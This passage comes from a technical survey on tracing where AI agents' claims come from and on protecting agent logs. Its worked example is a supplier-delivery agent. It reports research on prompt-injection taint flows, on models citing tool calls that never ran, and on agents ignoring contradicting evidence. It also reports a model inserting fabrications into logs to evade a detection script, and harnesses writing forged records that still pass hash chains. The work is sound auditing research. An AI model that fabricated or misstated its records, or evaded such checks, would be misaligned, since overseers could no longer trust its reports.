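4. Multiply the source's confidence, which is 1 for an original document, by the similarity.
5. Assign the rest to the model:

model's share = 1 − sum of the inherited confidences

In one recorded session, a sentence got 66% from a tool's output and 34% from the model.

The model's share actually measures how poorly the sentence matches its best source. A loose paraphrase of the news page would raise the share even if the model added no facts. A fact from the model's training would get a low share if a page in the context stated it in similar words.

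The benchmark for LMLineage has 71 sentences from answers to 10 questions in Chinese. A language model helped label each sentence's main source as the user's question, the web or the model, and an annotator reviewed the labels. Hou and colleagues then had three other models answer the same questions. LMLineage chose the right type of source for 79%, 72% and 66% of the sentences in those models' answers.

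These figures are rough because they come from so few sentences. The best result is based on 63 sentences, and its 95% range is about 69% to 89%. That range would be wider if it accounted for the sentences coming from only ten questions. The labels were also written for a fourth model's answers, so some may not fit the sentences they were used to score.

The percentages are less reliable than the choice of source. They differed from the actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average for the question of which source a sentence came from, and by about 18 points for the simpler question of whether it came from the input or the model. A common error was to trace a sentence to the user's question instead of the web page, probably because answers repeat the question's words. For example, C1 shares more words with "Which suppliers delivered late in March?" than with row d1.

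A harness could also ask the model whether an answer came from a document or from memory. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied what determines the reply in four open models. After a model had answered, the researchers edited its cache, the internal state it keeps for text it has already processed. Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache never changed the reply. Replacing the state for the question and answer with the state from another run, which had the same question and answer but a different document, changed the reply every time.

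The reply therefore draws on information left over from answering, so it is more than a fresh guess. But that information may show only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. The experiments also included only runs in which the model had given the expected reply, so they don't measure how often such replies are right.

### Summaries and stored memory

Agents that work over many sessions store notes for later use. Suppose the agent reads the news page in March and stores the note "The port strike delayed deliveries from Lyon." In May, the manager asks about the delays, and the agent retrieves the note and repeats it. A record of the May session correctly traces the claim to the note. But the note doesn't cite the news page or show that the agent guessed the causal link.

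Ordinary code can lose lineage. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that merged similar notes and rebuilt their metadata from a fixed list of fields. The system silently dropped every field not on the list, including each note's support count. The developers now run a test that fails if merging loses this information.

Language models also drop lineage. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations in which a fact or preference is stated by the user in one version and comes only from a weaker source, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion, in the other. They tested seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories.

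Claims from weaker sources entered memory 26% of the time, and in about two-thirds of those cases the note implied more authority than the source had. This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the other stored none of these claims. In a separate test where the instructions required the model to keep the claim, telling it to also preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement reduced the rate from 56% to 10%.

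### Following data across sessions

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, keep the link with a graph that persists between sessions. Their system, NeuroTaint, audits finished runs for security problems. A developer lists the tools that can bring in untrusted data (sources) and the tools that can do harm, such as sending an email or writing a report (sinks). Each tool call becomes a node in the graph, and the edges between nodes carry labels that name the original source. When the agent stores a note, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the note in a later session.

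NeuroTaint looks for three kinds of flow from a source to a sink:

- **Content:** the source's text reaches the sink, possibly reworded. NeuroTaint looks for a marker it planted in the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning.
- **Influence on decisions:** the source affects whether or how the agent calls the sink, but its content doesn't appear there. NeuroTaint asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the source.
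- **Reuse from memory:** the source and the sink are in different sessions, or stored memory separates them. The graph restores the link, and one of the other two checks must then confirm the flow.

If the agent wrote the May claim into a report, the graph could connect the report to the news page. The check for influence is weaker evidence of dependence than the experiments described earlier, because it relies on a language model to predict what the agent would have done.

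Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios contain a flow. NeuroTaint's F1 score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline based on FIDES, the labelling harness described earlier. Of the 30 flows across sessions or agents, NeuroTaint found 28 and the baseline found 5.

However, Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint detects, and two of them checked the labels. On two existing benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of flows, the two systems scored almost the same. The "safe-control policies" also used a threshold of 0.95 for similarity in meaning, instead of the usual 0.60. If these policies were used for the scenarios without a flow, the threshold depended on the correct answer, and the low number of false alarms would be weak evidence of NeuroTaint's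 accuracy.

The labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, which may differ from what happened in the run. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents instead of GPT-4.1 mini, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 94% to 55%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached the sink. In those runs, NeuroTaint would have been right to report no flow, but the benchmark counted a miss.

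The most important errors for lineage are false alarms between texts on the same topic. In 14 scenarios, the output covered the same topic as the source but did not come from it, and NeuroTaint reported a flow in all 14. If the supplier agent had stored notes on several port strikes, a claim about one strike could be given labels from the notes on the others.

### Handovers between agents

When one agent passes its work to another, it usually passes only text, so a guess and a well-supported finding can look identical. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a fault of the interface, which transmits the decision but not its uncertainty.

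In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) measured how unsupported claims change along a chain of five agents. They used claims labeled "not enough info" in the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although none had new evidence to verify it with. Some chains used one model throughout, and another used five different models, all with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

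In the baseline, agents received only text. In the other condition, they received a structured record with the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return the claim with its record. An automatic check then tested whether the final claim still meant the same as the original:

| Chain | Same meaning, text only | Same meaning, with record |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 62.7% | 97.0% |
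| Five models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

The format may explain much of this difference. An agent filling in a claim field can copy the claim, while an agent writing a summary is likely to reword it. Cao and Dou leave tests of the separate parts to later work.

They count a record as preserved if it passes five tests:

1. The output is valid JSON, a standard data format, and contains the text of a claim.
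2. The support status is the one the agent received.
3. The source is the same.
4. The evidence is the same.
5. The history and the number of handovers are right for that stage.

In the chain of five models, the pass rates were 100%, 100%, 99.7%, 64.6% and 99.9%. Cao and Dou score each agent against the record supplied at its own stage, so the final 99.9% measures only the last agent's step. That agent did not repair the damage done by the fourth, and at most 64.6% of records can have survived every stage.

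The five tests also don't compare the claim with the original. At the last stage, 99.9% of records passed, but only 95.7% of claims had kept their meaning, so at least 4% of outputs had a complete record attached to a changed claim. This is worse than a missing record, which would at least give the reader a reason for caution.

Status labels can also weaken without disappearing. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested instructions to stop work until some condition was met. When the handover put a deadline before the instruction, an auditing model found that part of the restriction had been lost in 28% of cases, and in none when the instruction was passed on directly. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) recommends separate fields for provenance, because handovers often preserve facts but lose the conditions attached to them.

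A safer design would keep the record away from the models. The harness could store it under an identifier, and the agents would pass on only that identifier with the claim. A program could then retrieve the exact record, although someone would still have to check that the claim had not changed.

### Evidence against the claim

Suppose the company also keeps a log at the warehouse gate, and the agent queries it. Row g4 of the log lists Cato's delivery as 2 days late, but d4 lists it as on time. The agent still reports C3, that no Turin supplier delivered late, and cites s3, d4 and a complete search of the delivery table.

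This record can pass every check described so far. The rows exist, nobody has altered them, the claim can be reproduced from them, and they support it. But the record omits g4. A test for dependence would also miss g4 if the model ignored the gate log, because removing g4 would not change the claim. A record of dependence would therefore be right to omit it.

The paired tags from the section on counts show what is missing. If a delivery counts as late when either log lists it as late, the lineage of C3 is

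s3·¬d4·¬g4

This equals 0, because g4 was late, so C3 is false. If a delivery counts as late only when both logs agree, the lineage is

s3·(¬d4 + ¬g4) = s3·¬d4

and C3 is true. A good record would therefore list g4 as contradicting evidence and state the rule for resolving the conflict.

Agents often don't report such conflicts. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) gave three open models a stored memory and a developer's instructions that contradicted each other. In 89% of 1,383 runs, the agent did not mention the contradiction. Part of the reason is that agents that acted through a tool call almost never wrote any text with it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) covers more than 25,000 runs of research agents and reports that they ignored evidence in 68% of the traces.

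In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), agents experimented on simulated gene networks to find a hidden fault. Where experiments could separate the true fault from a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent suspected gene G008 and ran three experiments on it. All three results favoured the true fault, but after another 14 experiments the agent still blamed G008.

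The difficulty was mostly in working out what each explanation predicted. Given a full log and the result that each explanation predicted for every experiment, the seven models chose correctly 88–100% of the time. Without the predictions, they were right 51–74% of the time. (The strongest of the seven, Claude Opus 4.6, is now several releases old.)

A harness could apply this to lineage by specifying what evidence would refute each claim, then checking for it in every observation in the run, including those the record doesn't cite. For C3, that evidence is a late March delivery from Turin in any log, which a simple query can find. For C4, someone would have to work out what the data would look like if the strike had not caused the delays, which is the step the models did poorly on.

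### Measuring claim coverage

Claim coverage is easy to compute:

claim coverage = claims whose record passes its checks / all claims in the answer

Claims marked "no source" need a separate count. Otherwise, a system could reach full coverage by marking every claim that way.

The list of claims should come from a separate program, because a model that overlooks a claim while writing records would also leave it out of the total. Coverage still depends on how the program divides the answer into claims. The two-sentence version of the supplier answer has full coverage if each sentence counts as one claim and a checker accepts both, but only 5/6 coverage if the program splits it into six claims, because the cause of the delays has no support. People can estimate the error in this measure by checking the division on a sample of answers.

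Low coverage can mean that the agent never found the evidence, or that it found the evidence but didn't cite it. *APTInvestBench* (2026) distinguished these cases for agents that investigated cyberattacks with reduced logs. For 73% of the findings that lost the support of their citations, the agent had not retrieved enough evidence. For the other 27%, the evidence was in the run record, so a program could have added the missing citation.

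### Why dependence coverage has no answer key

For dependence coverage, let L be the inputs that a record lists and M the inputs that mattered to the claim:

dependence coverage = number of inputs in both L and M / number in M

precision = number of inputs in both L and M / number in L

Four rows mattered to C1, if the model used the tables as a database would. A record that lists only s1 and d1 has 50% coverage and 100% precision. One that lists all seven rows and the news page has 100% coverage and 50% precision. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses a similar measure for models' statements about what influenced them. Its omission rate is the share of influential inputs that the model fails to name, which is 1 minus dependence coverage.

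M is hard to find. A harness could remove inputs, alone and in combination, and rerun the model. Because the model's answers vary even when nothing is removed, the harness would have to repeat each run and compare the results with repeated runs on the full context.

Different experiments give different versions of M. Removing d2 leaves the total in C2 at 9 days, so d2 seems not to matter, but changing d2 from on time to 4 days late should raise the total to 13. In a database, a definition of lineage can settle whether d2 matters, but applying one requires known rules, which a language model lacks.

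The model's knowledge from training makes M even harder to find. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the evidence behind the correct answers, and Claude-based agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents could therefore often reach the answer without the evidence, but the result doesn't show whether they used the evidence when they had it.

Researchers can create cases with a known source. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) does so by making sure the model has only one source available, either the context or its memory. In an ordinary run, both may contain the same fact.

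Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether four methods that score each passage's influence could distinguish passages a model had been trained on from passages it had not seen. They trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then asked questions with six passages in the context, three of each kind. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing a passage from the context does not remove what the model learned from it, so a passage can support the answer and still get a low score.

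Even in this test, the labels show only which passages came from the training documents. They don't show what an answer depended on, because the model could have read such a passage in the context, remembered it from training, or done both.

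## Protecting the record against forgery and omission

Suppose Borel loses its contract because of the agent's answer and disputes the record behind it. The company can produce each claim, the rows listed for it and the log of the run, and Borel can ask why anyone should believe them. Most of the checks described so far assume that the log is an accurate account of the run. Four parties could make the record false, each at a different point:

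| Forger | What it could do in the supplier run |
|---|---|
| The model | cite a query that never ran, or misstate what a query returned |
| Someone with access to the stored log | change d3 from 3 days late to 13 after the dispute begins |
| The harness | leave the news page out of the log, or log a row that the database never returned |
| The data source | serve a page about a strike that never happened |

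None of them has to be dishonest. A bug in the harness can do the same damage as a lie.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing a single character of the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same hash. A company can later show that its delivery table has not changed, but only if it has kept the table's hash somewhere a forger could not replace it.

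A *digital signature* ties the data to a person or program. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one. In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes the hash of the one before it, so removing or changing an entry in the middle breaks the next link.

Hasan, Sion and Winslett (2009), in *The Case of the Fake Picasso*, combined these tools to secure provenance. They track a document, such as a medical record, as it passes between people who may not trust each other. Everyone who edits the document adds an entry with their identity, their changes and a hash of the new contents. The entry also contains a checksum that covers the previous one:

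checksum of entry i = signature by editor i on (hash of entry i, checksum of entry i − 1)

Suppose a warehouse clerk, a carrier and an accountant edit the delivery file in that order. If the clerk later deletes the carrier's entry, the accountant's checksum no longer matches, and the clerk can't make a new one without the accountant's private key. An auditor who is allowed to read the changes can also find any edit that has no entry by undoing the changes one by one and comparing each earlier version with its hash.

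The end of the chain is less secure. Until someone adds an entry after the accountant's, the clerk and the accountant can together remove the carrier's entry and sign the shortened chain. Hasan and colleagues think no technical measure alone can prevent this. Accidental losses at the end are just as hard to detect. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a hash chain still verifies after losing its newest entries, because the remaining links are intact. The usual remedy is to deposit the latest hash with an outside party at regular intervals, so only entries added since the last deposit can disappear unnoticed.

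Hasan and colleagues' scheme records who wrote to a document but not who read it. They consider tracking reads impractical, because a person can read a file through an unmonitored channel and reproduce it from memory. Lineage for an agent's claims, however, consists mostly of reads, and a harness can log every read that passes through it.

### Receipts that the model cannot forge

Because the harness runs the tools, it can sign a record of each tool call with a key that the model never sees. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system of this kind, NabaOS. For each call, it creates a receipt with these fields:

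| Field | For the query that fetched the delivery table |
|---|---|
| Identifier | a unique number |
| Tool name | the database tool |
| Input hash | hash of the query |
| Output hash | hash of the returned table |
| Result count | 4 |
| Facts | selected values, such as "Acme, 6 days late" |
| Time and duration | when the call ran and how long it took |
| Signature | made with the harness's secret key |

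The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. After writing its answer, it labels each claim with the receipt it relies on and one of six categories, which Basu adapted from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. A program then checks the claim according to its category:

| Category | Check |
|---|---|
| Direct tool output | the claim's numbers and facts match the receipt |
| Inference from tool output | the premises appear in the receipt |
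| Comparison or analogy | the comparison is valid |
| Outside source | the agent fetched that source |
| Absence | the tool returned no results |
| Ungrounded | no check is possible, so the program flags the claim |

C3 is a claim of absence. It would fail if the model cited the receipt for the delivery table, because that table has four rows. It would pass if the agent had queried the database for late Turin deliveries and found none, even if the query covered the wrong month. C4 is an inference from the strike and the delays. Both premises appear in the tools' output, so C4 could pass with the label "inference", which at least shows the reader that no tool reported the cause.

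Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scripted answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error:

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claim that a search found nothing when it found something | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a direct observation | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

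NabaOS also wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free answers. These rates should be treated as rough. The six types have equal numbers of cases, so the overall rate should be their average, 87%, but Basu reports 91%. With 200 cases of each type, a single test run could not produce a rate of 94.2%, because every rate would be a multiple of 0.5%. Looking up an identifier should also catch every invented tool call, yet NabaOS apparently missed about one in seventeen.

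The signature has a gap too. Basu gives this formula, where HMAC is a kind of signature that uses the same secret key for signing and checking:

signature = HMAC(identifier, tool name, input hash, output hash, time; secret key)

Basu's signature formula doesn't include the result count or the facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Someone could change the count from 4 to 5 on a stored receipt and the signature would still match. A checker could use the output hash to detect the change only if they had the original table and counted its rows. Signing the whole receipt would fix this.

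The shared key also limits who can check a receipt. Borel can't verify the signature without the key, but if the company hands it over, Borel can forge receipts too. A public-key signature would let outsiders check receipts without being able to forge them, but the harness would still hold the private key and could sign anything. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) therefore concludes that NabaOS's receipts can't protect against a compromised operator (whoever runs the agent).

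### Binding a receipt to its claim

A genuine receipt can be attached to the wrong claim. Suppose someone attaches the record for C2 to a claim from April's run that the Lyon delays total 9 days. The record cites real rows and April's log is unaltered, so both pass their checks even though the rows describe March.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent such swaps by computing one hash over everything that belongs together:

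- the claim's text and its exact position in the answer
- each source passage, with its position, its wording and a hash of the text
- all events of the run in order, up to and including the answer
- the version of the source and whether the agent was allowed to read it

To check a receipt, a program reads the claim from its position in the stored answer and the passage from the stored source, then recomputes the hash. April's claim fails because it comes from a different answer and a different run. If a clerk corrects d1 after the run, the receipt still refers to the old version of the table, so the company has to keep a copy of that version.

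Hu and colleagues tried ten kinds of substitution, 128 times each, and the check caught 1,275 of the 1,280. They also tested simpler records. Here are the shares caught for two kinds of substitution:

| What the record contains | Receipt moved to another claim | Receipt moved to another run |
|---|---|---|
| Citation only | 11% | 2% |
| Citation and log, stored separately | 18% | 63% |
| Citation and log with the same run number | 23% | 95% |
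| Joint hash | 99% | 99% |

A run number catches most swaps between runs, but it can't reveal a swap among the records of C1 to C4, which all have the same run number. Checking each claim's text and position reveals those swaps. When Hu and colleagues removed that check, the share of swapped claims caught fell from 99% to 3%. Comparing hashes should catch every real change, so the five misses suggest either that some swaps exchanged identical content or that the software has a fault.

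The joint hash does not test whether the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues leave that to a separate check, and the simplest version accepts a claim if at least half of its distinct words appear in the passage. The integrity checks rejected all 144 receipts with altered hashes, quotes, positions or similar details, but this word test accepted all 16 unsupported claims that had been written to share words with their sources. The word test also drops one-character words, including single-digit numbers, so "Acme delivered 9 days late" would match "Acme delivered 6 days late" perfectly.

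The method also assumes that the harness logged the run truthfully. After the model has answered, the harness could insert a false event into the log before computing the hash, and the receipt would bind the claim to that event.

### When the harness writes a false record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined whether an outsider can check the record that a harness writes about its own run. They had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, most of them for programming, and quote the lines behind each verdict. None of the frameworks keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Three keep an append-only log, which the harness writes itself, and the other thirteen lack even that. A second model from another company also found no framework with a record that an outsider could check independently.

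Adding a hash chain would not fix this. Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a programming agent, and then made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because the harness computes each hash from whatever it writes.

Harnesses also leave things out of the record by design. SWE-agent, another programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If a reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects it and tells the model to send just one, but the log omits both the rejected reply and the rejection. For this or a similar reason, replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with the unmodified program, and nothing in those records shows a gap.

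A careful reader might hope to notice when something is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues took 115 records and made a copy of each with one entry removed, rewritten or invented. Three models and 20 people then judged whether each record had been altered, with three people reading each copy and the majority deciding:

| Reader | Altered records missed | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
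| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 63% | 10% |

Gemini missed the fewest alterations partly because it tended to label any record as altered. Newer models may do better. Clumsier forgeries would also be easier to detect, since Dai and colleagues refined theirs until a strong model could no longer tell the altered copy from the original when given both.

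Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 unaltered ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 unaltered ones. Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 records with an invented sentence, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. An investigator who starts with that question could therefore mistake a forgery for evidence.

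### A second log outside the harness

Whatever a harness writes in its log, it has to contact the model and act on the outside world. Dai and colleagues placed a second log at both points, beyond the harness's control. One part copies every request to the model and every reply. The other lists each program started and each file changed. A script then compares this log with the harness's record in both directions:

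- An entry that only the outside log contains is an omission from the harness's record.
- An entry that only the harness's record contains is an invention or a rewrite.

In the supplier run, the outside log would contain the model's request for the news page and the page text that the harness passed to the model. If the harness deleted both from its own record, the first comparison would reveal the deletion. If it added a fake query for late Turin deliveries to make C3 look better supported, the second comparison would show no matching request from the model.

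The best evidence comes from 84 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for which Dai and colleagues set all the rules in advance. The comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. It reported omissions in 15 of the clean records, but these were real because SWE-agent itself had dropped the replies.

In an earlier test, the script caught 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is less certain. The script needs a list of exceptions for text that a harness may legitimately add, and Dai and colleagues extended this list after reading the test records. With only the exceptions they had planned, the script would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records.

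They also gave a model the rules and the outside log and asked it to insert fabrications that the script would miss. The script caught all 65 attempts that used new wording but missed all 35 that repeated a sentence already in the record, because it checked only whether the outside log contained the sentence. A stricter version lets each entry in the outside log account for only one entry in the record. It caught all 50 attempts in a second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

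The outside log can contain false information if the harness also gives that information to the model. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues had a harness change the output of a failed software test to a pass before the model saw it. The copy of the model's traffic then contained the false result. In the 11 runs where a test had actually failed, the list of programs showed the failure because it included each program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure.

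If the harness changed d3 in the delivery table from 3 days to 13 before the model read it, the exit code would not reveal the change, because the database query would have succeeded either way. Detecting the change would require the database's own record of what it returned.

Borel also has little reason to trust the outside log if the company controls it. Model providers may hold an independent copy of part of the log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and the copies matched the outside log byte for byte.

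### Events that no log recorded

A second log makes the record more complete, but only for events that pass through it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't establish that a log is complete when the audited party supplies the entries. If that party omits an event, the signed entries and the checkpoint are the same as if the event had never happened.

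Proving that an agent did something is therefore easier than proving that it did not. If Borel suspects that the agent read a competitor's web page, one authenticated entry can confirm it. To rule it out, the company would need independent records that would have shown any such visit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events that reach the recorder.

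Logs can lose many events even when no one tampers with them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records are lost when several processes write to the same log at once. The log silently lost 9.66% of its records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. *No Decision Without a Record* adds that keeping a complete record is hardest when a system is under stress, and that several published designs let the agent continue when logging fails.

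A harness can instead refuse to act until it has stored a record of the action. A crash between the two steps then leaves a record of an action that may never have happened. For lineage, this is better than a missing record, because a reader who finds a query without an observation knows that something is unresolved, but would have no reason to look for a query that was never logged.

Numbering log entries can reveal some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in groups of agents, uses separate recorders for five kinds of event: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegated tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a log that skips from 41 to 43 is missing an entry. Numbering can't reveal an event that bypassed the recorder, because that event never received a number.

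*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) borrows a method from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals they catch again. Suppose a network log contains 80 of an agent's tool calls, a second log contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log therefore caught 48 of the first log's 80 calls, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all calls, then

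total calls ≈ 60 / 0.6 = 100

The two logs together list 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different calls, so about 8 are missing from both.

This calculation assumes that the logs lose events independently. If the same crash stops both logs, their records of earlier events will match closely and the estimate will be too low. In the study, the estimated range from two ordinary logs contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the state that the run left behind made it possible to count the missing actions. Even a good estimate is only a number, so it can show that lineage is incomplete but not which claims are affected.

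### Receipts from the service that was called

Figuera proposes that the service receiving a call should sign the receipt, because it receives the call directly and is not controlled by the harness. In Figuera's Sello protocol, the service signs the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and response. It encrypts these details for the agent's owner and adds the result to a public append-only log, so the owner can collect receipts without relying on the harness.

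The service needs the owner's public key for the encryption, and a dishonest harness might supply its own key instead. Sello therefore puts the owner's key inside the signed token that gives the agent access to the service. Changing the key would invalidate the token.

If the delivery database issued such receipts, a checker could detect that a harness had changed d3 before the model read it, because the hash of the altered table would not match the receipt. A checker could also detect that the harness had left the query out of its record, because the receipt would still be in the public log. The receipt contains only hashes, so the checker also needs the table itself.

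The protection depends on the service being independent of the operator. In the supplier example, the company runs both the agent and the database, so Borel would gain little from the database's signature. Figuera acknowledges that a service can collude with the operator and that a call to a service that doesn't issue receipts leaves no trace. Services also have no reason to adopt the protocol yet.

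### What an authenticated web session proves

The news site is independent of the company, but it is unlikely to sign receipts for the company's agent. Authenticated web sessions work without the site's help. They build on TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, which assures a visitor that a page came from the site. The visitor cannot pass this assurance on to anyone else, so a saved transcript proves no more than a screenshot. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) explains that the site and the visitor authenticate the page with the same secret key, so the visitor could forge a page that passes the same test.

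DECO adds a third party, the verifier, to the session:

1. The visitor and the verifier each hold one part of the visitor's key, so the visitor can't authenticate a page alone. To the site, the connection looks normal.
2. The visitor receives the page and commits to it, which means fixing its content in a way that the visitor can't change later.
3. The verifier reveals its part of the key, and the visitor can then prove that the committed page came from the site.

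The visitor can show the verifier the whole page, an excerpt, or only a fact about the page. The last option uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about data is true without revealing the data. For example, a person could prove that an official website lists them as over 18 without revealing their date of birth.

Excerpts can mislead because the agent could reveal the sentence about the port closure and hide another saying that ships had used a different port. DECO addresses a simpler form of this problem by requiring proof that an excerpt comes from the expected place, such as a particular field in a site's response. This suits structured data, but it would not make the agent disclose the rest of a news article.

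TLSNotary, an open-source project, offers a similar protocol. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) warns that the proof convinces only the verifier who took part. The visitor and the verifier could have invented the session together, so nobody else can rely on the proof alone, and nobody can add a verifier after the session ends. If Borel might want to check the news page months later, the company has to bring in a notary during the original session. The notary acts as the verifier without seeing the text and signs a statement that others can check. Borel then has to trust the notary, or the company can use several notaries and require them to agree. According to TLSNotary's *Introduction*, the software supports TLS 1.2 but not yet the newer TLS 1.3.

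Authentic input also matters for proofs that a program ran correctly. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that such a proof is still valid if someone has replaced a tool's response with invented data. If the harness supplies 13 instead of 3 for Borel's delay, the proof can still show that the program correctly added 6, 0 and 13 to get 19. The paper proposes authenticated web sessions to show where the inputs came from.

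A genuine page can still contain false information. Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server in their security definition and treat its response as the truth. Trust in a TLSNotary proof also depends on trust in the site. An authenticated session would show that the news site sent this text to the agent, but the reporter may have got the dates wrong, an intruder may have changed the article, or the site may show agents a different page from the one people see.

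Database rows have the same weakness, because a correct receipt for d1 will contain any mistake a clerk made when entering the row. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims that NabaOS marked "Fully Verified" were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned wrong data.

To find such errors, the company has to compare the source with another that obtained its information separately, such as the port authority's own notice about the strike. If two news sites copied the same mistaken agency report, the agent could collect a valid proof for each site, and both would contain the same error.

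## What lineage costs

Lineage can add four kinds of work to an agent's run: recording what happened, signing the record, asking the model again with less data, and proving cryptographically that a particular model produced the answer. Signing a record and checking it take milliseconds. Asking the model again and proving which model answered can each take many times as much computation as producing the answer.

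### Why polynomials grow

Row tags are small, but the polynomials built from them can become huge. Suppose the company had ten Lyon suppliers with three late deliveries each, and the agent claimed that every Lyon supplier had delivered late at least once. Leaving out the supplier rows, the lineage is a product of ten sums:

(a1 + a2 + a3) · (b1 + b2 + b3) · …

In this form the expression contains 30 tags. Multiplying it out gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 products of ten tags each, where each product is one way for the claim to hold.

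Claims about counts can have even larger lineage. In the rule that Lee and colleagues derived for "at least k rows", every set of k matching rows gets its own product. If 40 customers enjoyed a restaurant's burgers, the claim that at least five did has 658,008 products. Their system, Evergreen, returns only one. The five reviews in that product are enough to establish the claim, but they don't show whether it would still hold if one of them were fake.

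A *circuit* keeps the whole polynomial in much less space. It is a graph of tags, additions and multiplications that stores each repeated part once and links to it from every place that uses it. Let pᵢ be the tag of the i-th satisfied customer, and let T(i, j) be the polynomial for choosing j customers from the first i. Then

T(i, j) = T(i − 1, j) + T(i − 1, j − 1) · pᵢ

with T(i, 0) = 1, and T(0, j) = 0 when j is at least 1. The first term leaves customer i out and the second includes them. Since each entry reuses two earlier ones, the circuit needs at most 40 × 5 × 2 = 400 operations to represent all 658,008 products.

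One pass through the circuit shows the effect of deleting a review or changing its trust score. Probabilities must still be handled separately, because the same review appears in many products. A circuit is also hard to read, so a program has to extract the alternatives a reader wants to see.

The database also does extra work while the query runs, which is why ProvSQL leaves cell-level tracking off by default.

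### Measured costs for agents

The latest figures for a full cryptographic proof come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The table compares them with the costs of lighter methods.

| Source and work | Unit | Cost | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu: check claims against receipts | one response | 12 ms (stated limit: 15 ms) | scripted answers, no extra model calls |
| Hu and colleagues: write, verify and replay a receipt | one run | 0.19, 0.47 and 1.31 ms | excludes model calls and judging support |
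| Hu and colleagues: rerun the agent | one run | 16.88 s | compares the new log with the old one |
| Hu and colleagues: have a model judge support | one claim and passage | 0.73 s, 294 tokens | 384 labelled pairs |
| Lin and colleagues: remove one sentence at a time | one answer | over 2 hours, over 100 times the query's cost | research papers averaging 9,000 tokens |
| Lin and colleagues: BLIP's recommended method | one answer | 4–10 s, 1.1–1.4 times the query's cost | GPT-4o mini, five question sets |
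| Lee and colleagues: Evergreen without savings | one claim | $15.88, 331 s | Claude Opus 4.6, tables of 1,197–3,167 rows |
| Lee and colleagues: Evergreen with savings | one claim | $5.05, 261 s | same model and tables |
| Lee and colleagues: Evergreen with a cheaper model | one claim | $0.183, 228 s | Qwen3-VL, same tables |
| Solberg: prove a model's computation | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s, 6.4 cents | Qwen2.5-32B, one GPU |

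The units matter when comparing rows, because one response can contain many claims.

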